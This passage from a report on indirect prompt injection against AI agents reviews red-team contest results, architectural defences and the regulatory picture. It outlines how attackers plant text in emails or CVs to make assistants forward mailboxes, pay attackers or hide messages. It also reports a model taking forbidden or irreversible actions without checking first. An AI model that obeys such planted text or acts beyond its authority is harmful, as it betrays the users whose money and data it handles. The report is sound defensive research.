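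With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, attacks also succeeded more often on action-open requests (54.2%) than on requests where the user had specified everything (17.3%). An attacker can write the harmful action as another item on a to-do list. That item does not have to look like an instruction to an AI, so the detector has little to recognise.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI systems, tested newer models on a larger scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

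Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a comment in code. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action, which ordinary code checked, and its final answer concealed what had happened, which a language model judged. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an email assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

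Attackers succeeded against every model, least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Agents that call tools were the most vulnerable overall, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

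A model's general ability poorly predicted its resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Differences between developers mattered more, which suggests that training against injection has an effect.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model can therefore probably use it on many others.

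Several features of the contest make the percentages hard to apply to real agents:

- Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much.
- The agent had only one turn in which to act, so participants could not build up an attack over a longer exchange.
- Most models ran with their extended reasoning switched off. On the replayed attacks, Kimi K2 did slightly better with reasoning than without, at 30% compared with 35%.
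- Participants ranged from beginners to experts, and the rates average over all their attempts, including early drafts.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. This is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but the rates exclude harmful actions that the agent failed to conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. An attacker who wants money may not mind if the user finds out after the payment has gone through.

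The models all date from 2025, and their developers have released newer ones since, so the ranking is not a guide to current products.

### What happens when attackers try again

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

We can check this formula against the Claude Opus 4.5 coding figures from Narisetty and colleagues given earlier. They come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts its attacks to the model.

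| Attempts | Predicted if attempts are independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula's prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred. An adaptive attacker learns from failure, which should push the real figure above the prediction, so something else must be lowering it. Most likely, some targets are much harder than others. The attacker succeeds against the easy ones early, so most later attempts are against targets that have already resisted many times.

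This could happen if, for example, the attacker can never succeed against 37% of targets and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt would then be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The attacker would have beaten 34% of all targets after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. These figures almost match the reported ones, but three figures are not enough to prove that targets fall into two distinct groups, and the real differences are probably more gradual.

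If the explanation is broadly right, a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed against some agents and almost certainly fail against others, so the 63% is not each agent's chance of being compromised. An agent's owner may not know in advance which kind it is.

The Gray Swan competition had similar results. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that they would break about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so uneven effort explains part of the difference. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

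### The case for using these defences anyway

Familiar attacks succeed less often against newer models. In 2024, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in almost half of AgentDojo's cases. When Ma and colleagues later ran a fixed attack from the benchmark on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, it succeeded 0.3% of the time with no added defence. These results may exaggerate the improvement, because attackers have had less time to adapt to newer models. In the Gray Swan replays, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants had developed some of those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro.

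Added defences can also make attacks harder without stopping them. In one challenge from the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, and 0.4% succeeded once MELON was added. The evidence is uneven. In another challenge, a higher share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it, probably because of differences in who took part and how hard they tried. Each challenge also used only one pair of tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the planted text that researchers have found on public websites is unsophisticated.

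For an organisation that runs many agents, a lower attack success rate means fewer incidents, whether or not attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents each read one hostile email, a success rate of 8.5% leads to about 850 incidents, and a rate of 0.5% leads to about 50. The organisation would still have to limit what each of those 50 agents could do.

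## Why the defence belongs in the design

The software around a model can limit what the agent does after an attacker has deceived the model. The case for building that limit into the design has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data.
2. Attackers can adapt their text and try again.
3. The agent acts with its user's authority.
4. Some of the agent's actions are irreversible.
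5. Therefore the system should bound the harm an agent can do, even when an attacker deceives its model.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, somebody will probably deceive the model eventually. Premise 3 determines how much damage follows, and premise 4 determines whether anyone can repair it. The argument also assumes that the damage would be bad enough to justify the effort of preventing it, which is true of an assistant that pays invoices but not of every agent.

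### SQL injection and the missing grammar

Willison's comparison with SQL injection shows what a reliable boundary looks like. Suppose a company's website has a form for looking up invoices by supplier. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a database command. If the visitor types another quotation mark, it ends the name early, and the database reads the rest of the text as part of the command. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the command's structure before filling in the name, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as the name of a supplier to look for.

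Narisetty and colleagues place both attacks in an older class of flaws, in which a single channel carries commands and data. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program, and computers now do not execute memory reserved for data. In cross-site scripting, text that an attacker submits to a website runs as code in another visitor's browser, and websites now encode such text so that the browser only displays it. In each case, engineers solved or contained the problem by changing the system's structure, after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed.

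In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token. David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because security staff who know the older attack may expect an equally complete fix.

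SQL's grammar determines from form alone which part of a command is a value. It is hard to see how anyone could give English such a grammar, because the same sentence can be information or an instruction depending on what the user wants. "Please pay the balance to the account below" is information if the user wants a summary of the email, and something to act on if the user wants the bill paid. No parser can find that purpose in the sentence. A database can also compare a supplier's name with other names without understanding it, but an assistant has to interpret the email to be useful, and the attack works through that interpretation. Developers can keep the email away from the model that chooses the actions, but the boundary is then in the system rather than in the model.

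Premise 1 is only that nobody can guarantee the model's behaviour. Narisetty and colleagues distinguish this from the false claim that training and filters always fail. The premise also applies only to current models. Some researchers are trying to build the separation into the model itself, and if they succeeded, the argument would lose its first premise.

### Attackers who adapt and try again

Repeated attempts help an attacker in some settings but not in others. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

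A stranger who emails somebody's assistant may get no feedback, and failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging tool calls because an attacker who is still refining an attack may trigger calls that fail. But a stranger who cannot retry against one assistant can send the same email to thousands of others, and may need only one success.

Defenders adapt too, by training models on the attacks they collect. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of repeats of the same attack.

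### The confused deputy

Premise 3 describes a problem much older than language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it was installed, so that it could store usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer told the compiler to send debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

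Hardy notes that the programmers could not forbid output to other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. A ban on writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the output file, so a customer with no capability for the billing file cannot name it as the output file.

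*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition. Let (o, r) be a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

- a user U does not have the privilege (o, r);
- a deputy D does have it;
- U sends D a request;
- D exercises (o, r) as a consequence.

In variant A of the invoice attack, U is the stranger, D is the assistant, and the privilege is the right to forward the mailbox. The third condition fits only loosely, because the stranger sends no request to the assistant. The user's own request leads the assistant to the stranger's email.

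*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a narrower definition, in which the agent does something that its own user has no permission to do. For example, an employee without access to salary records asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the records using its own higher permissions. The invoice attack falls outside this definition because the user is allowed to forward the mailbox and to pay anyone.

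A company can solve the salary problem by running the agent with the employee's permissions, but the invoice assistant already runs with its user's permissions and is still vulnerable. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Some attackers already use prompt injection to exploit an agent's permissions. The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the "skills" (packaged instructions for agents) it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and none contained code that runs on installation. The company's research lead, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, explains that the agent already has the permissions and the attacker only has to persuade it to use them.

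David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair the compiler by letting it specify whose authority it was using, but this would not work on a model, which cannot reliably identify whose words it is acting on. The NCSC post therefore recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that constrains the system's actions. It advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

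The post also repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A useful assistant needs a more selective rule. Applied strictly, this one would prevent the invoice assistant from paying anyone once it had opened the supplier's email, because the supplier has no right to move the user's money.

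### Irreversible actions

A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a mailbox once a stranger has read it. A bank may recover a transfer if someone reports it quickly, but in variant B the user sees a normal confirmation and may not discover the fraud until the real supplier complains. Monitoring and clean-up would then come too late, so the limit has to apply before the action takes effect.

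A developer cannot rely on the model to check with the user before risky actions, either. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found some in which the model took forbidden or possibly irreversible actions without checking first. The review looked for undesirable behaviour in general, so such lapses are a risk even without an attacker.

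Designers can make premise 4 less true, for instance by holding payments for a day or moving files to a recycling bin before deleting them. These measures are limits that the system imposes, so they still support the conclusion.

### A design requirement compared with hardening

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, contrast two reasons to think an agent is secure. One is that the model is unlikely to obey planted text. The other is that the system permits only a limited set of actions, whatever the model generates.

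They tested the second by running two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 13 tasks with planted instructions. Software outside the model allowed only the tools and arguments that each task needed. The smaller model generated the attacker's tool call in 64% of its 156 attack episodes, but the software let the attack through in only 1.3%. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. That 7.7% was all 12 attacks on a single task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement about a pressure reading in a report the agent was supposed to write. The software could control where the agent wrote, but not whether the report was true. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the results are little evidence of how the software would fare against an attacker who studies it.

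Hardening, such as adding a detector or putting delimiters around emails, makes a successful attack less likely. Developers can do it at any time, and they measure the benefit by how far the attack success rate falls. A design requirement, by contrast, is a property that must hold. Developers settle it before they give the agent any tools, and they cannot release the agent until it passes a test for it.

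In Hardy's story, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An assistant that only reads email is in a similar position when its developer adds a payment tool.

For the invoice assistant, the developer could require two properties:

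- **Variant A:** during a request to pay an invoice, the runtime executes only inbox searches and at most one payment, whatever the emails contain.
- **Variant B:** the runtime pays only into an account that the user's company has verified for that supplier without relying on the email, whatever the emails contain.

The assistant needs both, since it could satisfy the first and still pay a thief. Even with both, a dishonest supplier could overcharge, so the developer might add a limit on the amount.

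Testers can check these properties without finding wording that deceives the model, because a script can stand in for the model and generate the attacker's tool call every time. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) used this method to test a call that redirected income from a simulated merchant account to an attacker. LangChain, a framework for building agents, executed the call by default. ScopeGate, a check that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, compared the account with a list maintained by the operator and refused the call. When a property is a condition of release, one forbidden call that gets through is enough to delay the launch. No detector could meet that standard, because detectors are expected to miss some attacks.

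The checks can have bugs too. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. This value never counts as greater than a limit, so the payment appeared to be within the limit. Mellafe Zuvic found the bug with a set of 48 hostile inputs and fixed it. The quality of checks also varies widely. Aljumaily and colleagues found that, of 33 attack variants, a plain list of permitted tools would admit 27, simple checks on arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and checks tied to the task only 1. Engineers can find and fix such errors one at a time, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a model's tendency to follow planted text.

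### Adding the defence later

Hardy's colleagues first tried to repair their system without rebuilding it. They added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two, and permissions unrelated to files required separate mechanisms. Relaxing the rules for opening files created holes in programs that had been secure, and tightening them broke legitimate programs.

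An invoice assistant that is already in use would present similar difficulties:

- **Permissions:** A single credential may cover both reading and sending email, and customers may have come to depend on the sending.
- **Data paths:** The runtime may add emails to the context without recording their source in a form that other software can use. When the model generates a payment, no program can then establish where the account number came from.
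- **Planning loop:** If the model chooses each step after reading the previous result, no plan exists from before it read the email, so there is nothing to compare the payment with.

Narisetty and colleagues compared how easily seven architectural defences could be added to an existing agent. They judged that four would require developers to rebuild the agent or replace the way it plans, and that one would partly fit an existing agent. The other two, Progent and FORGE, check actions just before they take effect and need no changes to the agent. The researchers conclude that adding such a check to an existing agent is a solved problem, at least in prototype.

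ScopeGate is an addition of the same kind. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents, and found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, though, none checks the values in each call against a policy, so a correctly formatted payment to the wrong account goes through. ScopeGate refuses a call unless the tool is on the operator's list, any restricted arguments have approved values, and the amount is within a limit. For some actions it also requires a key that prevents duplicates. ScopeGate's own designer ran two small tests of it. In one, an attacking model saw the reason for each refusal and revised its calls, but none of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. In the other, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

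Such systems weaken the claim that the defence must be present from the start. A company that always pays the same suppliers could add both properties to an existing assistant, using its supplier list and a rule about which tools each kind of request may use. But a check added later cannot use information that the runtime never kept. When a new supplier sends its first invoice, the account number is not on the list, and the check cannot tell whether it came from the user or the email. The check also misses actions that are not tool calls, such as the image request that carried data out of Copilot in the EchoLeak attack. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, because text that corrupts the call could corrupt the policy too.

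The history of SQL injection shows the danger of delaying defences. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. Better defaults followed a decade of breaches. He warns that the same could happen with generative AI, which companies are now building into most applications.

### Objections

One objection to building the defence into the design is that strong models already resist most attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The objection holds for an agent that uses this model and has modest powers, because the remaining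 risk may well be smaller than others the owner already accepts.

That argument does not hold for agents in general. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, seeing no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, since 0.977^129 is about 5%. The perfect score also seems to depend on safeguards outside the model, because Anthropic's system card gives an attack success rate of 3.70% without them. Under the same conditions, the rate for Claude Mythos 5, from the same company, was 29.7%.

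Many businesses also run cheaper models. In a comparison that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, 12 low-cost models attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, while 15 flagship models did so 19% of the time. A developer who relies on a model's resistance has to test that resistance again after every change of model, while a limit on payments stays in place.

Another objection is that people pay for agents because they can handle the unexpected, and restrictions reduce that ability. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) favour architectural defences in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* but concede much of this. A plan the agent may not revise fails if a software package turns out to be missing, and nobody debugging a program can list in advance every file they will need. AgentDojo, the standard benchmark, barely tests for this problem, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require a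 change of plan or policy.

Xiang and colleagues would let agents revise both. A model could judge the revisions, but it would see only short, structured descriptions and no raw text from outside. Ambiguous cases would go to the user.

The objection therefore holds against rigid rules for general-purpose agents, such as those that write and debug code, but not for the invoice assistant, which can pay a known supplier without the freedom to email strangers. Some agents would need wide freedom and could also do severe harm. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

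People fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still employ them. Xiang and colleagues observe that people often follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without verifying it. So it seems unreasonable to require that an agent be impossible to deceive before giving it any responsibility. But sensible employers don't rely on a clerk's alertness alone. They also limit the payments a clerk can approve, and have someone phone the supplier when its bank details change. The argument for building the defence into the design is that agents should have similar limits. Agents arguably need them more, because thousands of copies of one model may react to the same email in the same way, while a fraudster has to deceive each clerk separately.

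A final objection is that some agents can do so little that deceiving them hardly matters. This is true of an agent that only summarises public web pages, which needs no further defences in its design.

Owners can misjudge the stakes, though. Cline's triage agent only had to respond to bug reports, but it shared a cache with the release process. A summary can also do harm through the person who relies on it. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. The candidate could gain an interview even though the system has no tools. An owner who later gives a harmless agent access to email or money has to assess it again. Hardy's company missed that step when it gave its compiler a new permission.

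## What standards, regulators and developers ask for

Developers can choose not to design against prompt injection unless a law or contract requires it. Several official bodies have published relevant documents, but most are not binding. In a formal standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformance and "should" marks a recommendation, but neither word has legal force by itself.

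### The European standard and the UK code behind it

The closest thing to an official baseline is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, a European body that writes standards for telecommunications and computing. ETSI adopted the current version, 2.1.1, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

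ETSI's European Standard is based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which was published in January 2025 and is voluntary. ETSI published its own version as a technical specification that April and later made it a European Standard. The news service Wired-Gov reported that the government would update its code to match. The code also uses "shall", but its requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow it.

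ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. The numbered provisions don't mention it. One provision gives examples of attacks that developers should consider, all of which involve corrupting training data or working out its contents from a model's behaviour. However, ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and a supplier's email with hidden instructions fits that definition.

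Several provisions matter for an agent that reads outside text:

- Developers and operators shall design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks.
- They shall give a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs in order to function, and shall assess the risks of those permissions.
- Developers shall tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and operators shall tell end-users.
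- Developers shall test the security of every system they release, and should test again after a major update.
- Developers and operators should make human oversight possible.

Only the rule on permissions is clearly an architectural limit. It would stop a developer from giving the invoice assistant access to personnel files, but it would not prevent variant B, in which the money goes to the attacker's account, because an assistant that pays invoices needs permission to pay.

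The rule on withstanding attacks sets a goal but does not specify a method. Operators choose their controls by considering cost and their own risk tolerance, and ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. A company could probably install a detector, document the remaining risk and claim to conform.

The duty to tell users about unresolved threats may have more effect in practice. No developer can yet fully resolve prompt injection, so a company that claims conformity should be warning the users of every agent that reads outside text.

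### What EU law requires, and when

Conforming to EN 304 223 does not prove that a company complies with EU law. Some European standards do have that effect because the European Commission has linked them to a particular law. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for the Estonian edition of EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

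Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. It does not name prompt injection, though the wording about inputs could well cover it. The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider may choose between architectural limits and other defences.

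Whether Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies depends on a system's purpose, not on how much damage an attacker could do with it. A system that scores job applications is normally high-risk, so its provider would have to consider candidates who hide instructions in their CVs. An assistant that pays a company's invoices is probably not high-risk, even though an attack on it could cost far more.

Providers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

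Other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them adversarially and protect them against cyberattack. These duties cover the model and its infrastructure, but do not require a company that builds an agent around the model to limit what the agent can do.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software with or without AI. It does not name prompt injection either, but its design duties come closer to the architectural approach. Manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings, limit the points where an attacker could get in, and reduce the impact of an incident. The last duty could support a cap on payments. But manufacturers decide how to meet these duties based on a risk assessment, and the Act generally does not cover purely online services.

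The Cyber Resilience Act's design duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include an agent's tendency to obey planted text, though regulators may read the definition more narrowly. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its manufacturer documents the protection it provides.

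### Guidance from security agencies

Government guidance addresses prompt injection more directly than legislation does. The fullest example is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and the NSA in the US and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May.

The agencies discuss prompt injection by name and give the example of a phishing email that leads an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. In another scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a term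 Hardy used in 1988.

Much of their advice concerns the system around the model. They recommend that developers:

- define explicit control flows, so that an agent's plans cannot take it beyond authorised actions;
- restrict the agent to an approved list of tools;
- separate the roles of coordinating, reading and acting;
- check authorisation for every request, rather than once at start-up;
- require human approval for high-impact actions, with the designer or operator deciding which actions those are.

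That last condition matters because planted text could persuade a model that an action needs no approval. The agencies also recommend filters, adversarial training and a clear ranking of instructions in the prompt, all of which depend on recognising or resisting an attack. They write that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks, which fits how filters have performed against adaptive attacks. They do not say which measures a developer with a limited budget should adopt first.

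The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice assistant, but much of the guidance explains how to control agents that take high-impact actions. Because the agencies recommend deploying agents in stages, they probably mean that organisations should start with minor tasks and extend an agent's powers only as they gain evidence. The agencies call strong governance and human oversight "essential prerequisites", but they have no power to enforce this, and the guidance is worded as recommendations throughout.

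### NIST and its centre for AI standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that many American companies and agencies follow. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked industry how companies secure agents and measure the results. CAISI warned that agents may be open to "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Through NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, CAISI also encourages industry to develop its own standards and open protocols. The initiative promotes secure agents but imposes no requirements on developers.

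NIST's most specific position is in a blog post of 27 October 2026 on managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the post. The ten principles would keep an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST names prompt injection as a threat and considers guardrails alone "insufficient". It wants deterministic access decisions, which do not depend on what the model has read.

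NIST's principles concern architecture, but the work is at an early stage. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy every principle, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide. It asks organisations to apply the principles according to the risk of what their agents do.

Prompt injection is peripheral to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published the same month, because the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices and calls AI "super intelligence", as a September 2026 executive order requires of federal agencies. The agencies recommend limiting each agent's access to what its task needs and, where possible, limiting its network connections to an approved list.

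Both measures would help against planted text, but the document is about agents that exceed their instructions. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. According to a footnote, prompt injection counts as an instruction, so it is not treated as the primary cause of such an incident. A company could therefore follow the reporting advice and not report an agent that forwarded a mailbox because planted text told it to. The leak could still count as a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, which covers threats to the confidentiality of information from any cause.

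NIST is also revising its classification of attacks and defences, whose terms other standards use. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of the new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, and it will take comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents. The previous edition, from March 2025, already treated indirect prompt injection as a separate type of attack. The classification contains no requirements, but shared terms make it easier to write them later.

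### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* on 9 December 2025. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do, often by indirect prompt injection. Other entries cover tool misuse, abuse of an agent's privileges, and false information planted in its memory.

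OWASP recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions. It also recommends "least agency", its term for giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. Volunteers and companies write OWASP's lists, and nobody has to follow them, but they influence how organisations assess risk. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work as a basis for threat modelling, so a company that followed their advice would consider prompt injection.

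### What the developers say

The largest developers agree with the security agencies that prompt injection remains unsolved. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its AI browser, OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Much of the post describes how OpenAI trains the browser's model to resist attacks, using an automated attacker it built to find weaknesses.

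Anthropic also warns in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. It reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, which it still considers a meaningful risk. The company has since reported better results.

Google and Microsoft put more emphasis on the system around the model. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (2025), Díaz, Kern and Olive set out three principles for agents: clearly identified human controllers, limited powers, and actions that people can observe. They would combine fixed rules with defences that rely on a model's judgement, because they consider neither sufficient alone. Microsoft, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), also distinguishes measures that make an attack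 less likely from deterministic ones that limit its effects, though both kinds failed in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (3 June 2026), the Forum holds that robust agent security "should not rely on detection alone". It recommends deterministic controls that sit outside the agent's reasoning and that planted text cannot override, such as limits on tools and permitted actions. This is close to the case for a design requirement, and the Forum's members would bear some of the cost of one.

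The Forum does not call for a requirement, though. It calls its brief a preliminary overview and warns that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. It also says developers share responsibility for security with the businesses that deploy agents, the makers of tools, and users, since the damage grows with the permissions a user grants. Sharing responsibility is fair when a company chooses to connect an agent to its bank account, but less fair to a private user, who can grant or refuse permissions but cannot rebuild the agent to check where an account number came from.

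The companies' admissions deserve some weight because they concern weaknesses in products the companies sell. They may also serve the companies' interests, since a customer who has read that no agent is immune will find it harder to complain after an attack. The companies guarantee customers nothing in these statements, and each can change its policy at any time.

### Where "baseline requirement" means a rule

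The table shows the position in November 2026.

| Text and date | Whom it binds | Names prompt injection? | Wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, version 2.1.1, December 2025 | Anyone who claims conformity | In the introduction only | Mostly "shall" | Limited permissions, and resistance to attack by any method |
| UK code of practice, January 2025 | Nobody; voluntary | In the introduction only | "Shall" and "should" | Much the same as the ETSI standard |
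| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No | "Shall" | Measures appropriate to the risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products; reporting since 11 September 2026, design duties from 11 December 2027 | No | "Shall" | Secure defaults, fewer ways in and less damage, based on a risk assessment |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 1 May 2026 | Nobody | Yes | Recommendations | Architectural limits, together with filters and training |
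| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Nobody; voluntary | In a footnote that sets it aside | Recommendations | Limited access and approved network connections |
| NIST's identity principles, 27 October 2026 | Nobody | Yes | Recommendations | Access decisions that do not depend on the model |
| NIST's draft classification of attacks, 9 November 2026 | Nobody; open for comment | Yes, in the 2025 edition | Definitions | Nothing directly |
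| OWASP agentic Top 10, 9 December 2025 | Nobody | Yes | Recommendations | Limits on tools, permissions and autonomy |
| Frontier Model Forum, 3 June 2026 | Nobody, including its members | Yes | Recommendations | Deterministic controls as well as detection |

None of these texts contains a binding rule that names prompt injection and requires architectural limits against it. The two EU laws are binding, but they let companies choose the method, and their main design duties do not apply yet. The clearest calls for architectural limits are in non-binding guidance. "Baseline requirement" therefore describes a professional opinion about how to build agents, which security agencies and the largest developers broadly share.

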